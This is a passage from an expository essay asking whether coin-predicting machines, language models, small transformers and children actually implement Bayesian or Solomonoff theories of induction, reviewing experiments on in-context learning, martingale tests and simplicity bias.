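The Bayesian machine stores a weight for every possible bias of the coin. It starts with equal weights, updates them by Bayes' rule after each toss, and predicts with the weighted average. After three heads and one tail, both machines give heads a probability of 4/6. Their predictions always match, because the weighted average simplifies to the counting machine's formula.

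We can still tell the two machines apart by interfering with them. If we erase the weights for all coins that favour tails, the Bayesian machine's predicted probability of heads rises from 67 to 73 per cent, while the counting machine has no such weights to erase.

Whether a machine implements a theory therefore depends on how much the theory specifies. If it specifies only what to predict from which tosses, both machines implement it. If it also specifies that a learner should weigh hypotheses and update the weights, only the Bayesian machine does. Futrell and Mahowald discuss critics who use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to make a similar point about language models, that a model can match what people compute without using the same algorithm.

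### Do language models predict like Bayesians?

Language models learn in two ways, and a theory of induction could be true of one but not the other. Training changes a model's weights. After training, the model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

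Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, which the model must infer to predict the rest of the document. A prompt full of examples lets it infer a concept in the same way:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

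To test this, they generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five artificial concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on the documents, then gave the models prompts with up to 64 examples. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest examples, a 4-layer transformer was right 60.2 per cent of the time, a 16-layer one 84.7 per cent and an LSTM 95.8 per cent. In-context learning failed when a transformer had trained on only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

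A Bayesian who gave the new concepts a prior of zero would also fail on them, so these results fit the theory, but they are not evidence that the model implements it. Xie and colleagues' proof applies to a model that has learned the distribution of the training documents exactly. Any system that has done so must agree with the sum above, because the sum is one way to calculate that distribution's predictions. The counting machine agrees with a Bayesian calculation for the same reason.

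Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that a model could fail. Suppose the Bayesian coin machine, after three heads and one tail, imagines the next toss before predicting the one after it. With probability 2/3 it imagines heads and then predicts heads with probability 5/7. With probability 1/3 it imagines tails and then predicts heads with probability 4/7. The average is

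(2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3

which is the same as before. Imagined tosses contain no information, so on average they should not change the prediction. This is called the *martingale property*, and every Bayesian learner that considers the order of the data irrelevant must have it.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 tosses of a simulated coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian's would.

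Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested did not use a form of Bayesian inference that treats order as irrelevant. But a Bayesian learner that allowed for a change of coin partway through the tosses could also fail the test, and training on ordinary text could lead a model to allow for such changes. Falck and colleagues recognise that long continuations also exaggerate small errors. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each toss has a 22 per cent chance of making one within 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance within 100. Failures on shorter continuations are therefore stronger evidence against this form of Bayesian inference.

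Later work has not settled on one answer. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale test and offers a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they become coherent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a Bayesian account to large models when they learn from prompts and when researchers alter their internal activity directly. *Position* (2026), a paper about coordinating AI agents, reviews the conflicting results and suggests that models may behave like Bayesians in some conditions but not others.

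### Looking inside small networks

Researchers can train a small network on a task with a known Bayesian answer and examine how the network reaches its answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched the exact answer to within a fraction of a bit on two such tasks. For one task, the networks trained on sequences of 20 symbols. When they were tested on sequences of 30 or 50 symbols, their error grew smoothly, with no jump after the 20th symbol, which suggests that they were repeating a procedure rather than recalling memorised sequences.

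The researchers also disabled the network's attention heads, which move information between positions, one at a time. One head in the first layer mattered much more than the others, and they interpret it as setting up the list of hypotheses. The experiment shows that the network relies on this head, but a network that used counts instead of weighted hypotheses would also rely on some of its parts.

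*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines the internal activity of 45 networks after they have read two observations. Each observation shifted the activity by the same amount whichever came first, and the shifts also lined up in contexts held out from training, as one would expect if the networks were adding up evidence. But the part of the activity that encoded belief reflected only which way the evidence pointed, not how many observations pointed that way. If each of two independent observations favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1, Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 to 1 after one and 9 to 1 after both, but a belief that reflects only the direction is the same in both cases.

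A transformer could in principle do the full calculation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a network's internal activity already contains the probability of each task given the data, two more transformer blocks can turn those probabilities into an approximately Bayesian prediction.

A rival account is that transformers carry out gradient-based learning while reading a prompt, in effect fitting a small model to the examples by a series of corrections. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) reports that theoretical work has shown suitable transformers can do this. For simple problems, such as fitting a straight line, this method can give nearly the same predictions as a Bayesian calculation, so researchers would have to look at the intermediate steps to tell which one the network uses.

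### Do networks follow Solomonoff's theory?

Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to patterns that short programs can produce. Neural networks have a similar bias even before training. For example, a tiny network might classify bowls of oatmeal by whether they are hot, bright or reeking. It has a random weight for each feature, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and predicts "tasty" if the total is above zero. If all three weights are negative, which happens with probability 1/8, it predicts that no bowl is tasty. If all 256 possible labellings were equally probable, the chance of this very simple one would be only 1/256.

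In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Chris Mingard and colleagues argue that deep networks have a similar preference and review several lines of evidence from functions with yes-no inputs. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes one of these, an experiment in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights and found that simple functions came up disproportionately often. The preference depends on how engineers set the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues show that in an extreme "chaotic" regime, every function becomes equally probable.

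Simple functions come up more often in these networks because more settings of the weights produce them, even though no part of the network measures simplicity. A learner could implement a prior this way without storing it anywhere. If it kept drawing random weights until it found a setting that fitted the data, it would choose each function with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule requires. Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so how closely it approximates this procedure is an empirical question.

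In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's predictor by training them on the outputs of random programs. The programs used a language with seven instructions and were limited to 1,000 steps and 256 output symbols each. With unlimited data and a network able to learn the resulting distribution, this training would lead to a computable version of Solomonoff's predictor.

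Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler kind of sequence for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. The largest transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from that predictor's, which they take as a sign that the transformer was implementing a Bayesian mixture. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while LSTMs did best. The exact predictor applies the same procedure at any length, so the transformers had learned at most a version of it that worked for short sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee their networks are universal predictors.

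Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small imperfection can matter. Suppose a network's total expected loss exceeds the ideal Bayesian predictor's by at most η bits, and the ideal predictor gives the true source a prior of w. The network's total squared error on that source is then at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If η is 0.001 and w is about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), the limit is about 1,170, compared with about 14 for the ideal predictor. The proof that the error can become this large uses a network that is perfect except after one very rare opening. If that opening has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the network can predict "50 per cent" for the next 1,048 symbols and still add no more than 0.001 bits to its expected loss. However, the extra error averaged over all sources, weighted by the prior, is at most proportional to η.

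Xie and colleagues' experiment also suggests that good average predictions are weak evidence about how a learner handles rare cases. Their LSTM was slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer at predicting held-out documents, but much better at learning from prompts, which were unlike the documents.

Some researchers think ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff's theory. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei imagine a program that contains a trained model and a compressed version of a text, and reconstructs the text. The program can be shorter if the model predicts the text better, so Wan and Mei interpret training as a search for short programs. But any compression method yields such a program, and Solomonoff's predictor has to add up all the programs that fit the text, giving each a particular weight.

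Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the claim that language models estimate Solomonoff induction. They had 26 versions of language models predict strings of digits from a class of 177,591 programs, and compared the models with a simple code that predicts from the frequency of each symbol so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 assigns any data at least a tenth of the probability that the code does, so it is never more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, worse. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits worse than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits worse than the code, as a mixture would if it gave the code a smaller weight, while others kept falling further behind.

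Zenil and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token cannot by itself make it implement Solomonoff's theory, because the model learns only the probabilities in its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since they used the same objective but chose data in which short programs were more common.

Another of Zenil and colleagues' experiments shows that implementing a theory doesn't make it correct. An explicit program-search method was given the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64 by giving more weight to shorter programs. It predicted 65.4 per cent of the bits correctly, averaged over 48 sequences. A method that gave equal weight to every mechanism compatible with the first 16 bits got 74.8 per cent. The first method did implement a preference for short programs, but that preference did not help on these sequences.

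### Do language models experiment with words?

In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models use *variational induction*, the reasoning behind controlled experiments. To find out which switch controls a light, people flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. In a language model, the words of the context correspond to the switches and the next word corresponds to the light. After "The English word 'dog' translates to the German", the next word should be "Hund". Changing "German" to "French" or "dog" to "cat" changes the next word, while changing "word" to "token" does not.

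Pietsch concedes that language models do not directly apply this method. He argues that a network that responds wrongly to the words that make a difference will predict some training sentences badly, so gradient descent will tend to correct it. This gives a reason to expect a trained model to fit the theory, if the text is varied enough. But any learner that predicts varied text well, including a Bayesian one, must respond to the words that make a difference. Buchholz and Raidl (2025) describe the same training as testing and rejecting hypotheses. Pietsch objects that gradient descent makes small adjustments instead of discarding whole models. He is right, but gradient descent also doesn't search for pairs of sentences that differ in one word.

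He also contrasts variational induction with simply counting instances, and points out that developers usually remove repeated sentences from training text. Yet his own calculation shows how much counting remains. If a word follows a context in a fraction y of cases and the model gives it probability x, the average loss is

−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

which is smallest when x = y. The model does best by matching the observed frequency.

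When several words change at once, it may be impossible to tell from the text which of them matters. Suppose the only examples are "The English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "The English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'". Pietsch says that narrow layers in a network force it to compress information and so to choose a simple model. With such examples, this preference for simplicity determines what the model learns, rather than the comparison of differences. He is right that the preference is not specific to language, but it is still an inductive bias.

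### A grammar program and a child

Anyone can check whether a Bayesian grammar program implements a theory of induction by reading its code. In Perfors and colleagues' scoring method, changing a grammar's prior changes its score exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the code states the theory in a form that the processor can execute. People had to supply the grammars, so the method implements a theory of how to choose grammars, not how to invent them. Implementing a theory also does not make it correct. Counting repeated sentences reversed the result, even though the calculation followed the theory equally well both times.

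We know much less about children. They accept some incorrect verb forms and later reject them, as a learner that minimises description length would, but other kinds of learner could do the same. Even perfect speech would not settle which kind of learner a child is. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) points out that an ideal learner's predictions can match a language as closely as one likes without any guarantee that the learner has recovered its grammar.

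| Learner and theory | Do its conclusions fit? | Do its workings carry the theory out? | Can it state the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar program, Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes | Only as code |
| Small transformers on artificial tasks, Bayes' rule | Closely | There is partial evidence | No |
| Large language models, Bayes' rule | In some tests | Unknown | Yes |
| Young child, shortest description | In some cases | Unknown | No |

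Futrell and Mahowald note that a model may use an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about grammar than to produce ordinary text. The same could be true of questions about probability, so the language model's "yes" in the last column is not evidence for its entry in the column before.

Researchers can vary the evidence a child receives, though they cannot edit the child's beliefs. They could teach children invented verbs, change how often each verb occurs and how many other verbs allow both forms, and check whether children start to reject the unattested form when the calculation predicts they will. Correct predictions across many combinations would be much better evidence than a single match, but they would not distinguish a child who weighs whole grammars from one who, like the counting machine, uses a shortcut that always gives the same result.

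### Does every learner implement its own theory?

For any learner, we could in principle list every possible body of evidence and the conclusions the learner would draw from it. This list counts as a theory of induction because it specifies what to conclude from any evidence, and the learner fits it perfectly. If "every learner implements its own theory" means only this, it is true but adds nothing to the claim that every learner has a bias. It would be just as true of a learner that expects emeralds to be grue, or of one that looks up its answers in a table.

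Under a theory of this kind, a learner also cannot make mistakes. If GPT-4's predictions drift, the drift is part of GPT-4's own theory. The theory that Falck and colleagues tested was more informative because a model could fail to follow it, and several models did not follow it.

The claim says more if the theory is much shorter than the list, predicts conclusions that nobody used in constructing it, and describes steps that researchers can find inside the learner. They can then test whether the steps do what the theory requires. Suppose a network is deciding whether a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent. It considers both equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 50 per cent. Researchers locate the activity that seems to encode these odds and change it to the value that should represent 3 to 1 in favour of the 80 per cent coin. If the activity really works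 as the odds, the prediction should rise to

(3/4 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 65 per cent

They then show the network a toss that lands heads. Heads is four times as probable with one coin as with the other, so the odds should become 12 to 1 and the next prediction should be about 75 per cent. If the network makes both predictions, and does so for many other starting odds and tosses, that is good evidence that it implements Bayes' rule on this task. A network that had only memorised which predictions follow which sequences would not be expected to pass. A network that passed could still have a poor prior, since a learner can update perfectly from a strong initial belief that emeralds are grue.
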